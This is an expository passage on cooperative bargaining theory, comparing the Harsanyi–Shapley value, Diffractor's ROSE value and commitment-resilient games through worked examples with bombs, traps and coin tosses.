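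In 1963, John Harsanyi proposed a correction that extended Nash's model of variable threats so that a coalition has to use the same action to help itself and to hurt outsiders. Roger Myerson also extended Nash's model to many parties in 1978. Both schemes are complicated to apply, but Elon Kohlberg and Abraham Neyman later found a much simpler formula for Harsanyi's solution, often called the Harsanyi–Shapley value.

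### Threat power

Kohlberg and Neyman's formula uses the threat power δ(S) of each coalition. To find it, treat the coalition as one player and everyone else as another. Each side coordinates its actions, and the two play a zero-sum game over the difference between their total payoffs. Threat power is the value of that game:

δ(S) = max over S's actions of min over the others' actions of [total payoff of S − total payoff of the others].

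The outsiders' threat power is always −δ(S), because both sides can randomize and the outsiders play the same game from the other side. For the coalition of everyone, δ is the best joint payoff.

| Coalition | Threat power | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Erin | 0 | she refuses, since signing would leave her 6 behind |
| Frank and Grace | 0 | Erin refuses |
| Erin and Frank, or Erin and Grace | 6 | Erin signs, and the pair gets 12 against 6 |
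| Frank alone, or Grace alone | −6 | the other two get 12 against 6 |
| all three | 18 | Erin signs |

A party's share comes from averaging twice. Let δ(*i*, *k*) be the average threat power of the coalitions of *k* parties that include party *i*. With *n* parties, party *i* receives

[δ(*i*, 1) + δ(*i*, 2) + … + δ(*i*, *n*)] / *n*.

Erin's threat power averages 0 alone, 6 in pairs and 18 in the full group, so she receives 8 dollars. Frank has a threat power of −6 when acting alone. His two possible pairs have threat powers of 6 and 0, which average 3, and the full group has 18, so he receives 5 dollars. Grace also receives 5 dollars. If refusing also brought Erin a fine of 6 dollars, she would do as well by signing as by refusing in the fight against the other two. Her threat power when acting alone would fall to −6, and all three would receive 6 dollars.

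The formula follows from five conditions. Four correspond to Shapley's, and the fifth, the axiom of balanced threats, requires every party's share to be zero if every coalition, including the coalition of everyone, has zero threat power. *Cooperative strategic games* motivates this axiom with the example of a public official who might use her authority to shift rewards from one group to another. If neither she nor anyone else can do this, nobody should receive anything for such a power. Kohlberg and Neyman (2018), in *Games of threats*, had already shown that similar conditions lead to a unique division when the starting point is a list of threat powers rather than a game.

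The axiom doesn't address whether parties should be rewarded for having weapons, but the formula does reward them. The formula equals the coco value for two parties and, like the coco value, never gives a party less than its maximin value and never leaves a party worse off for gaining an action, however destructive.

An earlier version of *Cooperative strategic games*, from which Erin's case is adapted, shows how valuable the power to block a project can be in a large group. If a project benefits everyone equally and needs one regulator's approval, the regulator's share approaches a quarter of the total benefit as the group grows. If two regulators must both approve, their combined share is about 42%. If either one can approve the project alone, their combined share is only about 8%, because a group that can't persuade one of them can turn to the other.

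Punishment also lowers the regulator's share. If the expected penalty for refusing without good reason is a fraction *c* of the lost benefit, a single regulator's share is multiplied by (1 − *c*)². An expected penalty of half the lost benefit therefore reduces the share from 25% to about 6%.

The number of coalitions doubles with each new party, so calculating the shares exactly soon becomes slow. In *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, Chen, Richley and colleagues (2026) instead estimated the shares from a random sample of coalitions. In a test with 12 players and 3,000 sampled coalitions, sampling saved a great deal of time and caused fairly small errors.

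Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in games that change during play, such as those used to train several learning agents together. One way to extend the formula to these games is to measure each coalition's threat power over the whole future. Another is to apply the formula afresh in each situation the players reach, counting the shares they expect later as part of their payoffs. Chen and colleagues proved that the two methods always give the same result for two players but can give different results for three. In their experiments, the methods usually identified the same players as stronger but sometimes assigned them substantially different amounts.

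### Why averaging the ROSE value fails

The Harsanyi–Shapley value can also be calculated by letting the parties join in a random order. Lim shows that it is the Shapley value when a coalition's worth is

*v*(S) = [δ(everyone) + δ(S)] / 2.

This is also the coco value that S would receive if it bargained as a single party with everyone else. In the sale, Erin adds 9, 6 or 9 dollars depending on whether she joins first, second or third, so her average contribution is again 8 dollars.

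Any other two-party rule could replace the coco value in this procedure. Diffractor tried the two-party ROSE value, which resists threats, hoping that this resistance would extend to larger groups. Most of the ROSE value's good properties survived, but a party could end up with less than it could guarantee itself without an agreement.

Diffractor's example is a shared house containing a bomb that will explode unless someone puts a dollar into it. In the calculation, the bomb is a party that gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose two housemates, Hal and Ivy, each get 10 dollars if the house survives and nothing if it doesn't. The only action they can take is to pay. The best joint payoff is 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 dollars.

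The two-party ROSE value gives sensible results for each way of splitting the three parties into two sides. When the bomb faces both housemates, it gets 0 and they get 19. When the bomb and Hal face Ivy, she gets 10 and they get 9, because Hal would keep the bomb quiet for his own sake even if she paid nothing. The same holds with Hal and Ivy swapped.

Using these amounts as the coalitions' worths causes a problem. The bomb adds nothing if it joins first. It also adds nothing if it joins last, because the housemates' 19 dollars already allows for paying it. But if Hal is first and the bomb joins him, the coalition's worth falls from 10 dollars to 9. Hal alone was worth 10 because the calculation assumed that Ivy would pay for the bomb while it was on her side. The bomb is therefore charged a dollar for joining Hal, and the same happens if it joins Ivy. Since the bomb joins second in a third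 of the orders, its average share is −1/3 of a dollar.

With *k* housemates, the bomb can take any of *k* + 1 places in the order. It adds nothing in the first and last places and −1 in each of the *k* − 1 places between them. Its share is therefore

−(*k* − 1) / (*k* + 1).

This gives the bomb −1/3 with two housemates and −8/10 with nine. The bomb can get 0 by exploding, so it explodes in both cases. Nine housemates who each valued the house at 10 dollars would together lose 90 dollars because the bomb's payoff under the rule was 80 cents too low.

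A person could be in the bomb's position. A project may require her to give something up, and every group that includes her may count on others to compensate her. If the rule then leaves her with most of the loss, she is better off refusing.

### Ranking the parties in random order

Diffractor's fix ranks the individual parties instead of treating each coalition as a single player. The parties move in a random order, and each gives those who move later the least that will secure their help. Each party's final share is the average of what it gets across all the orders.

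For three parties, let *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ be their moves, in order, and *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ their payoffs. Party 3 responds selfishly unless somebody pays it to do otherwise. Two quantities describe what the others can obtain from it. The first is what parties 1 and 2 can keep between them after paying party 3 to do what is best for all three:

A(*m*₁, *m*₂) = max over *m*₃ of [*u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃] − max over *m*₃ of *u*₃.

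The second is what party 2 could keep if it ignored party 1 and paid party 3 to do what was best for the two of them:

B(*m*₁, *m*₂) = max over *m*₃ of [*u*₂ + *u*₃] − max over *m*₃ of *u*₃.

Party 1 has to leave party 2 as much as it could get by ignoring party 1, so the first share is

R₁ = max over *m*₁ of [max over *m*₂ of A − max over *m*₂ of B].

Party 2 can then guarantee party 1 this amount, choose its move jointly with party 1 and keep the rest of what they can extract:

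R₂ = (max over *m*₁ and *m*₂ of A) − R₁.

Party 3 makes a similar offer to the other two. It guarantees them their shares if all three do what produces the best joint payoff W, and it keeps what is left:

R₃ = W − (max over *m*₁ and *m*₂ of A).

As in the two-party case, parties can randomize, and those who move later see the probabilities but not the result.

In the order Hal, bomb, Ivy, where the old method went wrong, A is 19 − 10 = 9 if the bomb doesn't explode and 0 if it does. If the bomb ignores Hal, it gets −1 by not exploding or 0 by exploding, so its best is 0. Hal's share is 9 − 0 = 9. He and the bomb can extract 9 together, so the bomb's share is 0, and Ivy keeps the remaining 10.

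The old method would have given Hal 10 dollars in this order. It subtracted only 9 from the total of 19, because the bomb and Ivy could get 9 as a team if she paid for the bomb. The new rule uses what the bomb could get by acting in its own interest, so Hal can't count on Ivy to pay for it on his behalf.

The other orders work in the same way.

| Order | First party gets | Second party gets | Third party gets |
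|---|---|---|---|
| bomb, housemate, housemate | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| housemate, bomb, housemate | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| housemate, housemate, bomb | 10 | 9 | 0 |

The bomb gets exactly 0 in every order. Each housemate averages 9.50 dollars, so each in effect puts 50 cents into the bomb.

The next table gives the results of all four rules for the sale and the house.

| Rule | Erin | Frank and Grace, each | Bomb | Hal and Ivy, each |
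|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of guaranteed totals | 12 | 3 | 9.33 | 4.83 |
| Harsanyi–Shapley value | 8 | 5 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| two-party ROSE value, averaged over coalitions | 6 | 6 | −0.33 | 9.67 |
| many-party ROSE value | 6 | 6 | 0 | 9.50 |

The Harsanyi–Shapley value never leads to an explosion, but it lets the bomb gain as much from the house as the people who live there. If the bomb explodes, both sides get nothing, so neither the bomb nor any coalition that includes it has to end up with less than its opponents in a fight. The many-party ROSE value gives the bomb only enough to compensate it for not exploding. It also gives Erin nothing for her power to refuse the sale, since she wants it to go ahead anyway.

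### What is proved and what is given up

Diffractor proved the following for any number of parties who can pay each other:

- The shares add up to the best joint payoff.
- No party gets less than its maximin value or more than the highest payoff it could reach without being paid.
- The rule is threat-resistant and continuous.
- Redundant actions make no difference, and neither does treating payments as moves in the game.
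- Identical parties get equal shares, and a party that has no choices and always gets 0 receives nothing and doesn't affect the others.
- If the parties play two unrelated games, their shares add up.

The three-party formula shows why the rule is threat-resistant. If party 1 destroys *x* dollars of party 3's utility, each maximum in A and B falls by *x*, so neither A nor B changes. If party 1 destroys *x* dollars of party 2's utility, A and B both fall by *x*, which leaves R₁ unchanged because it depends only on the difference between them. Parties 2 and 3 don't gain from their power to destroy either, because it would help them only by lowering what the earlier parties could extract, and each maximum in the formula can be reached without destroying anything.

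The main loss under the repaired rule is that a coalition no longer has a single worth that depends only on how it would fare as one player against everyone else. What it can get now depends on the order in which its members and the outsiders move. This makes the formula harder to understand and to calculate. Diffractor got the four-party version wrong at first and noticed only because adding a party with no choices changed the result. Five parties have 120 possible orders, and ten have more than three million. Sampling orders at random would help, but each order still requires a nested calculation, and Diffractor knew of no efficient way to do it.

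Gaining an action can hurt a party that moves later, though never one that moves first, so it may also lower the average. Diffractor didn't prove that a party who always gets more than another from the game must also receive a larger share. There is also no proof that this is the only rule with the listed properties, so another rule might resist threats equally well and divide the gains differently.

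### Agreements that no coalition can block

All these rules choose one division and assume that the parties will keep to it. But some parties might do better by leaving together, or might be able to disrupt the agreement with a threat. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that everyone can achieve together and that no coalition can improve on by acting alone. *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (Bludov and Musin, 2026 version) extends this idea to coalitions that can threaten outsiders.

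This definition gives each coalition a list of the payoffs it can produce for its own members and a list of the payoffs to outsiders that it can threaten or veto. A coalition blocks a division if it could give all its members more by acting alone, or if the outsiders' payoffs fall strictly within the range it can threaten. A division is stable if everyone together can achieve it and no coalition can block it in either way. For example, if someone whom the others abandon can cause them a total loss of 1, the others must get at least 1 between them for their arrangement to survive.

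The lists are part of the description of the game, and the model doesn't include what a coalition would lose by carrying out its threats. It can therefore show whether an agreement would hold, but not whether making threats benefits a coalition.

Threats can make every agreement unstable. In one of Bludov and Musin's examples, three parties can produce nothing, either alone or together. Without threats, they could stably agree on 0 each. But if party 3 threatens any division that gives parties 1 and 2 less than 1 in total, and the other coalitions have no effective threats, then a stable division would have to give parties 1 and 2 at least 1 between them and party 3 at least 0. No such division is possible because there is nothing to divide.

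In the example with party 3's threat, every set of payoffs is blocked, even if parties can divide their time among several coalitions. In ordinary games without threats, dividing time this way always leaves some set of payoffs unblocked. For instance, each of three pairs might operate half the time, which would use all of everybody's time. Such payoffs are stable only in a weaker sense, because each coalition that operates must be able to produce its members' payoffs, but all the parties together need not be able to.

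Bludov and Musin prove that a stable division exists if a game meets three conditions. The conditions use the term "exposed". A division is exposed at a coalition if the coalition could produce its members' payoffs by itself or if the outsiders could threaten those payoffs.

1. Strict ordinal convexity on proper unions: take any two coalitions that together leave somebody out, neither of which contains the other. If a division is exposed at both, it must be exposed, with some room to spare, at the coalition formed by merging them or at the one formed by the members they share.
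2. Strong dominance symmetry: however the parties split into two camps, either each camp can threaten everything that the other could produce, or each can produce more than the other could threaten.
3. Balance: take any set of coalitions that could use all of everybody's time between them. If each of them could either produce its own members' payoffs in a division or threaten the outsiders' payoffs, everyone together must be able to achieve that division.

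The first two conditions are enough for the part-time kind of stability, and the third ensures that everyone together can achieve the result. A game that fails one of these conditions may still have a stable division. The example with nothing to divide fails the second condition because party 3 can threaten everything that parties 1 and 2 could produce, but they can't do the same to party 3.

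## Bargains without money, and threats the rule does not stop

The ROSE value assumes side payments, but many bargainers have nothing to transfer. Two political parties that form a government usually can't pay each other for a policy, and their utilities have no common unit. Diffractor used an imaginary currency to extend the rule to such cases. Some threats that change the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't change the outcome under the extended rule. Other threats still benefit whoever makes them, even when the bargainers have real money.

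### An imaginary currency

In the earlier example of Carol and Dan, the first plan gives her 5 and him 10, and the second gives her 10 and him nothing. Moving from the first plan towards the second, Dan loses two units of utility for every unit Carol gains. At that rate, if one of his units is worth 1 token of an imaginary currency, one of hers is worth 2. Both plans, and every lottery between them, are then worth 20 tokens in total.

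The ROSE rule can now divide the tokens. If Carol has the initiative, she insists on the second plan, which is worth 20 tokens to her. Dan gets nothing, but he would also get nothing by refusing. If Dan has the initiative, he insists on the first plan, which gives each of them 10 tokens. On average, Carol gets 15 tokens, or 7.5 of her own units, and Dan gets 5. They can reach these payoffs without transferring tokens by tossing a coin between the plans. An agreement that achieves the rule's payoffs without transfers is called a ROSE point.

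Most exchange rates fail that check. If a unit of either person's utility were worth one token, the first plan would have the highest total, 15 tokens, and the rule would give each person 7.5. No lottery can give them both that much, because Dan gets only 5 when Carol gets 7.5. To pass, the exchange rate has to match the slope of the Pareto frontier (the line or curve of Pareto-optimal outcomes) at the agreement it leads to.

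When each side can only accept or refuse a proposal, the condition is short. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the number of tokens that a unit of each party's utility is worth. Both must be positive, and the agreement must maximise λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂. With a₁ and a₂ as each party's best acceptable deal, as in the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula, a ROSE point satisfies

λ₁(a₁ − u₁) = λ₂(a₂ − u₂).

Each party gives up the same number of tokens from the best deal it could have hoped for. This is the equal-sacrifice rule with an exchange rate taken from the frontier. The Nash solution instead gives the parties equal gains, in tokens, over the disagreement point, at least where neither is left with its worst possible share.

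### When disagreement gets worse

Because the condition starts from each side's best deal, the disagreement point matters only if it changes that deal. Suppose Alice and Bob must divide a cake of size 1, and each values a piece at its size. If they get nothing without an agreement, all three rules give each of them half.

Bob then finds a way to make failed talks cost Alice as much as the whole cake is worth to her. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, 0). Let *x* be Alice's share. The Nash solution maximises

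(*x* + 1)(1 − *x*) = 1 − *x*²,

which is largest when *x* is 0, so Bob gets the whole cake. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sets (*x* + 1)/2 equal to 1 − *x* and gives Alice a third. Under ROSE, the most that either could get is still the whole cake, and the exchange rate is one to one because whatever one gives up the other eats. The condition is therefore 1 − *x* = 1 − (1 − *x*), and Alice keeps her half.

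If Alice loses some other amount *D* when talks fail, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her 1/(2 + *D*). The Nash solution gives her (1 − *D*)/2 until that reaches zero.

A good alternative to agreement still helps. Suppose Alice can get 0.4 on her own. She won't accept less than that, so Bob can get at most 0.6. The ROSE condition becomes 1 − *x* = 0.6 − (1 − *x*), and her share rises to 0.7.

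| Disagreement point | Alice's share: Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

This relates to Treutlein's worry that a disagreement point made of threats may lead to a coerced agreement. Treutlein mentions threat-resistant bargaining as relevant work.

However, this protection is weaker when the victim has something besides her share to hand over. Alice had nothing else, but suppose she also owns a second cake of the same size and could give it to Bob, and count her payoffs from the point where she keeps it. When disagreement is at (0, 0), Bob can't ask for any of her own cake, since she would rather walk away. When it is at (−1, 0), she would give up both cakes rather than see the talks fail, so the most Bob could get rises from 1 to 2. The ROSE condition is then 1 − *x* = 2 − (1 − *x*),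 which leaves Alice with 0, the same as under the other two rules.

### The coin-flip dictator

Suppose Carol and Dan toss a coin and the winner chooses the plan. The winner may choose any plan that the loser would not walk away from. A winner with several favourites picks the one that is best for the loser. Carol and Dan's ROSE point gives each of them exactly what they would expect to get from this toss. Other ROSE points can give both parties more than such a toss, but none gives either party less.

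At a ROSE point, each player gets at least the average of what they would get from their own favourite agreement and from the other player's favourite. No other agreement is worth more tokens in total at that point's exchange rate, so if they moved to Alice's favourite, Bob would give up at least as many tokens as Alice gained. Her gain would equal her loss at the ROSE point, which is the same as Bob's loss there. Bob's payoff at the ROSE point is therefore at least as far above his payoff from her favourite as it is below his payoff from his own. The same argument holds for Alice.

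If either party would rather toss a coin for the decision, the proposed agreement isn't a ROSE point. The toss gives neither party a reason to lie about its favourite, since a party that lied and won would get something it likes less.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both fail the test for Carol. They give her 5 and about 6.7, while the toss gives her 7.5 on average. Yet *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2014) states that both solutions are at least as good for everyone as a random dictator. The two results are compatible if the loser of Rachmilevitch's toss gets only the disagreement payoff. Carol then gets nothing when Dan wins, so she expects 5 from the toss and both solutions pass. Under the version that ROSE points satisfy, Dan's favourite plan still gives her 5 when she loses, which raises her average to 7.5.

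The test seldom narrows the choice to one agreement. The solution in *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem* includes every Pareto-optimal outcome that is at least as good for both parties as the midpoint, which is often a long stretch of the frontier.

### More than one ROSE point

The ROSE condition can also allow several agreements. Suppose Alice and Bob have three plans to choose from and can't pay each other. Alice's favourite gives her 10 and Bob 0, Bob's favourite gives her 0 and him 10, and a compromise gives each 8. Disagreement gives both nothing. Both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions select the compromise. It is also a ROSE point, because each party gets 2 less than under their favourite plan and a one-to-one exchange rate fits the corner of the frontier where the compromise lies.

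But a lottery that selects the compromise with probability 5/8 and Alice's favourite with probability 3/8 also qualifies. It gives her 8.75 and him 5. Moving from the compromise to Alice's favourite gives her 2 more units and Bob 8 fewer, so one of her units counts as four of his. Her loss of 1.25 therefore counts as 5, which equals his loss. The mirror-image lottery, which gives Bob 8.75 and Alice 5, is a third ROSE point. Alice and Bob can therefore each cite the rule in support of a different agreement.

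The Nash solution avoids this because the product of the gains has a single peak on the frontier. ROSE points are where the product of the two losses levels off, and that product can have several peaks with dips between them. In the example, this product is 6.25 at each lottery and 4 at the compromise.

Mariotti and Villar (2005), in *The Nash rationing problem*, met a similar difficulty in asking how a group should share an unavoidable loss when its members' utilities can't be compared. They showed that no rule that gives a single answer satisfies the obvious adaptation of Nash's conditions. Their rule allows every point that maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with weights that make everyone's weighted loss equal. For two parties, this is the ROSE condition if each party's loss is measured from its best acceptable deal.

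Diffractor proposed to treat the choice among ROSE points as another bargaining problem. Neither Alice nor Bob will do worse than in their own worst ROSE point, so they can first agree on that as a floor, which is 5 for each in the example. Neither can then get more than 8.75, and the ROSE condition for this smaller problem allows the compromise and two lotteries much closer to it. Each party's worst outcome among these gives them about 6.9, which becomes the next floor. The one after that is about 7.6, and the floors approach 8. If the parties lose patience after a few rounds, only a small difference remains to be settled. In a comment under *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a reader had made a similar suggestion for choosing a fallback. The parties could stop refining it once the remaining difference was too small to justify further calculation, and let one of them or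 a lottery decide.

Diffractor had not proved that the floors always converge on one agreement. One reviewer suspected that every ROSE point might remain a ROSE point in the next round. An older result rules this out for two parties. Soileau (2008), in *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat*, considered bargainers who, if they fail to agree, toss a coin to decide which of them dictates the outcome. Neither would accept less than their average payoff from the toss, so they can discard every agreement that gives either of them less. They then imagine the same toss over the remaining agreements, and so on. Each round after the first at least halves the range of payoffs in dispute, so the range shrinks to a single point. ROSE points always give each party at least as much as the toss does on average, so a floor set by the worst of them rules out at least as much as the toss does.

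The floors have to be binding, though. A critic in the discussion pointed out that the parties approach the frontier without ever reaching it, so one obstinate party could still threaten to destroy everything over the small gain that remains. Diffractor replied that a failed round would only send the parties back to the previous floor. That answers the objection if both parties honour the floor. In Soileau's model the question doesn't arise, because the coin toss is assumed to take place. Diffractor also conceded that an opponent can always choose to be unreasonable, but argued that one can at least respond so that he doesn't gain by it. The response is to accept unfair offers only some of the time. A comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* casts doubt on such policies, because the threatener has the same reason as the target to adopt a strategy that ignores what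 the other side does.

A ROSE point always exists in a two-party problem like the cake or the three plans. The product of the losses is zero at each party's favourite and positive in between, so it must peak somewhere on the frontier. At the peak, a small step along the frontier changes the two losses by equal percentages in opposite directions, so the losses are equal when converted at the local exchange rate.

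Nobody has proved that the ROSE value always yields at least one consistent set of exchange rates in general games, where the parties can do more than accept or refuse. Diffractor proved this for a family of rules, but the ROSE value fails one of the theorem's conditions. The condition requires a party's share of the tokens to stay above some positive amount even when its utility is worth almost nothing in the imaginary currency. Converting that share back into utility would then give the party an impossibly large payoff, so the search for consistent exchange rates can exclude such extreme ones. Under ROSE, the others give a party only the minimum that secures its help, and this minimum shrinks along with the value of its utility. Diffractor expected that most of the proof could be saved.

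### A button and a trap

Now suppose Alice and Bob can pay each other again. Bob chooses between *x*, which gives Alice 0 and him 10, and *y*, which gives Alice 6 and him 0. The best joint payoff is 10, and Bob can get all of it by choosing *x*, so both the ROSE and coco values give Alice 0 and Bob 10.

Suppose first that Alice has a button that lowers Bob's payoff by 20 whatever he chooses. Pressing it lowers both the best joint payoff and Bob's highest possible payoff from 10 to −10, so Alice still can't extract anything and the ROSE value remains (0, 10). In the contest that determines the coco value, Alice presses the button and Bob's best reply is *x*, which leaves his payoff 10 below hers. The coco value therefore gives her 10/2 + 10/2 = 10 and him nothing.

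If Alice has a trap instead of the button, she can set it before Bob chooses. The trap leaves him with −1000 if he picks *x* but does nothing if he picks *y*. This is a conditional threat, and the cancellation that made the button worthless no longer happens. With the trap set, the best joint payoff is 6, from *y*, and the most Bob can get for himself is 0. Alice can therefore extract the difference of 6.

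The order of moves now matters. If Alice has the initiative, Bob guarantees her those 6 dollars in return for leaving the trap unset. He chooses *x*, pays her and keeps 4. If Bob has the initiative, he commits to *x*. Setting the trap would then gain Alice nothing, so he keeps all 10. The ROSE value averages these two outcomes, giving Alice 3 and Bob 7. Under the coco value, Bob escapes the trap by choosing *y* and gets 6 dollars less than Alice, so the value gives her 10/2 + 6/2 = 8 and him 2.

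The table adds some other buttons and traps.

| Alice's weapon | ROSE: Alice, Bob | Coco: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| button that costs Bob 20 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| button that costs Bob 2000 | 0, 10 | 1000, −990 |
| trap that leaves Bob 5 if he picks *x* | 0.5, 9.5 | 2.5, 7.5 |
| trap that leaves Bob 0 if he picks *x* | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |
| trap that leaves Bob −1000 if he picks *x* | 3, 7 | 8, 2 |

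Under ROSE, the trap reaches its full value once *x* is no better for Bob than *y*, because he then has no reason to pick *x*. Making the trap harsher only lets Alice set it less often. If the trap would leave Bob with −1000, a 1% chance that she has set it is enough to make *y* his better choice.

Alice's gain is always limited because she has to leave Bob the most he could get from any response. That amount is at least his payoff from the jointly best response, so she can't extract more than her own payoff from that response, which is at most 6 dollars. She collects it in only one of the two orders, so the trap is worth 3 dollars to her on average. Bob loses the same 3 dollars, because they still choose *x* and have 10 dollars to divide.

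Alice would therefore pay up to 3 dollars for a trap and nothing for a button. Under the coco value, she would pay 10 dollars for the smaller button and 1000 dollars for the larger one. ROSE greatly reduces the reward for inventing ways to hurt people, but someone who can punish every response except surrender still gains.

If both parties had perfect traps, whoever moved first could insist on their own favourite outcome. Each would have an even chance of getting their way, much as with the coin-flip dictator, and side payments would let them share the gains from a better joint choice. In the example, Alice's trap alone is enough, since Bob can already take his favourite when he moves first. The result depends on limiting the parties to one round of commitments. If Bob could commit to *x* before Alice had the chance to set the trap, it would be useless to her.

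### Punishments that look like rewards

It is hard to fix this by strengthening threat-resistance so that a rule also ignores conditional harm, because much of ordinary bargaining has the same form. The trap takes 1010 dollars from Bob if he picks *x*. Suppose Alice could instead give him 1010 dollars for picking *y*, at no cost to herself, which would look generous. The trap is equivalent to this reward combined with a fine of 1010 dollars whatever Bob does, and threat-resistance already requires a rule to disregard the fine. With the reward, the best joint payoff is 1016 and Bob's best selfish payoff is 1010, so Alice can extract 6, as with the trap. Unlike the trap, though, the reward adds wealth that the parties can share.

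The same payoffs can also describe morally opposite situations. Let *x* mean that Bob takes some tools from Alice's shed, where the tools are worth 6 dollars to her and 10 to him, and let *y* mean that he leaves them alone. The trap is now a guard dog. Under the ROSE value, Bob gets the tools for nothing if there is no dog. If there is one, he pays Alice 3 dollars, half of what the tools are worth to her, but under a rule that ignored all conditional harm he would again pay nothing. One reader defended the ROSE value with a similar case, arguing that a burglar shouldn't be able to disregard the owner's power to defend her home.

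If the tools are in Bob's shed and belong to him, *x* means that he keeps them and *y* that he hands them over. Alice's trap is then clearly extortion, but the payoffs are the same as before. A rule that uses only the payoffs must treat both cases the same, so it can't stop an extortionist without also stopping an owner who sets the same trap. Distinguishing the two would require a baseline, such as a list of who owns what, which the parties may dispute.

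That doesn't rule out a better compromise between the two cases. Soon after proposing the ROSE value, Diffractor announced a candidate rule that seemed to resist conditional threats, then found that it didn't. Diffractor later described a second candidate as provably free of the problem, but said it still needed a lot of work. Neither that rule nor its proof seems to have appeared since, and nobody seems to have published a proof that such a rule is impossible.

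## Games that commitments cannot change

The ROSE value allows only one round of commitments. Another approach is to let players commit to anything and look for games in which commitments don't change the result. Someone who writes the rules of a market or an auction can often choose among several games that serve the same purpose, and may find one in which players gain nothing by making threats.

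### Absolute commitments

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) considers absolute commitments, which are irrevocable and can depend on other people's commitments as well as their actions. Its example starts from the letters of last resort, in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. That order is an absolute commitment because it responds to the British orders before anyone has acted on them. The prime minister must then either provoke an attack or give up the deterrent.

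Smart contracts come close to this ideal. They are programs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers jointly maintain, and nobody can change them once they are running. Anyone can read them, so one contract can respond to the contents of another. A contract that makes a threat can demand that the other party use one particular program and check for an exact match. It therefore doesn't need to work out what every other program will do, which no program can do.

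*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) shows how to include such commitments in a game. It represents the game as a tree of moves and a commitment as a cut, which removes some of a player's own later moves. The player must keep at least one move at every point, and must make the same cut at points it can't tell apart. Letting a player commit adds a new first move, with one branch for every possible cut. If several players can commit, the first to commit can make its cuts depend on the cuts the others make after it.

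A game is Stackelberg *k*-resilient if letting any *k* different players commit, in any order, does not change which combinations of payoffs the players can get in a subgame perfect equilibrium. It is fully resilient if this holds when all the players can commit. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a dominant firm that commits first and a rival that responds.

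### A coin and a bomb

In Landis and Schwartzbach's simplest example, player 2 has a coin that she can keep or give to player 1. If she keeps it, player 1 can either do nothing or set off a bomb that kills them both. The payoffs, with player 1's listed first, are (1, 0) if player 2 gives up the coin, (0, 1) if she keeps it and player 1 does nothing, and (−∞, −∞) if player 1 sets off the bomb.

Without commitments, player 2 keeps the coin because she knows that player 1 would never set off the bomb, and the result is (0, 1). If player 1 can commit, he commits to setting off the bomb unless she gives him the coin. She then hands it over, and the result is (1, 0). If both can commit and player 2 goes first, she can commit to keeping the coin whatever he does, and the result stays at (0, 1). But a game is resilient only if its result stays the same under every order of commitments, so this game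 is not resilient.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a quick way to compute every outcome that the first player to commit can force. Landis and Schwartzbach restate it for two players who can see each other's moves. Call the player who commits first the leader and the other the follower, and suppose that every move is a choice between two branches. Starting from the ends of the tree, the method finds a set of forceable outcomes for each point:

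1. At an ending, the set contains only that ending.
2. Where the follower moves, an outcome from one branch's set stays if the other branch's set contains something worse for the follower.
3. Where the leader moves, everything in both branches' sets stays. The leader can also add any ending below that point that the follower prefers to something in those sets.

The third rule covers outcomes that the leader can reach only with the follower's help. The leader can demand that the follower commit to helping, and threaten something worse if she refuses.

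In the coin game, player 1 is the leader. He chooses between peace and the bomb, so the set at that point is {(0, 1), (−∞, −∞)}. Player 2 moves before him, and her other branch contains only the gift, (1, 0). The gift stays in the set because annihilation would be worse for her, and peace stays because giving up the coin would be worse. Annihilation drops out because nothing in the other branch is worse for her. Player 1 can force either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and he chooses (1, 0).

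### Checking larger games

The method takes time roughly proportional to the number of points in the tree times the number of endings. A designer can test a two-player game for full resilience by running the method twice, once with each player as leader, and comparing the results with the equilibrium without commitments.

Larger games are much harder to test. Landis and Schwartzbach show that even 1-resilience is NP-hard to check for three players who can't see all of one another's moves, so a fast general test would solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. They prove this by turning a logic circuit into a game. One player sets the inputs to true or false by cutting moves, and the other two reproduce the circuit's logic by following their own interests. The first player gains from committing only if some choice of inputs makes the circuit's output true. With an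 unlimited number of players, even when everyone can see every move, the problem becomes PSPACE-hard, which is probably harder still. These results concern the worst cases, so a designer may still check a small game by hand.

If a game's equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome, we can tell without calculation that the game is fully resilient. No player has a reason to change the outcome by committing.

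Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that a game that is resilient when *k* players can commit is resilient when fewer can. One of their examples shows that the converse is false. Jo moves first. If she goes left, Lee chooses between outcomes A and B. If she goes right, Kim chooses between C and D. The table ranks the outcomes for each player from 3 (best) to 0 (worst).

| Outcome | Who chooses it | Jo | Kim | Lee |
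|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lee, if Jo goes left | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | Lee, if Jo goes left | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | Kim, if Jo goes right | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| D | Kim, if Jo goes right | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Lee would choose B and Kim would choose C, so Jo goes right and they end with C. No player can change this outcome by committing alone. But if Jo commits first and Kim second, Jo can commit to going left unless Kim commits to D. If Kim refuses, Jo goes left and Lee chooses B, which is Kim's worst outcome, so Kim commits to D.

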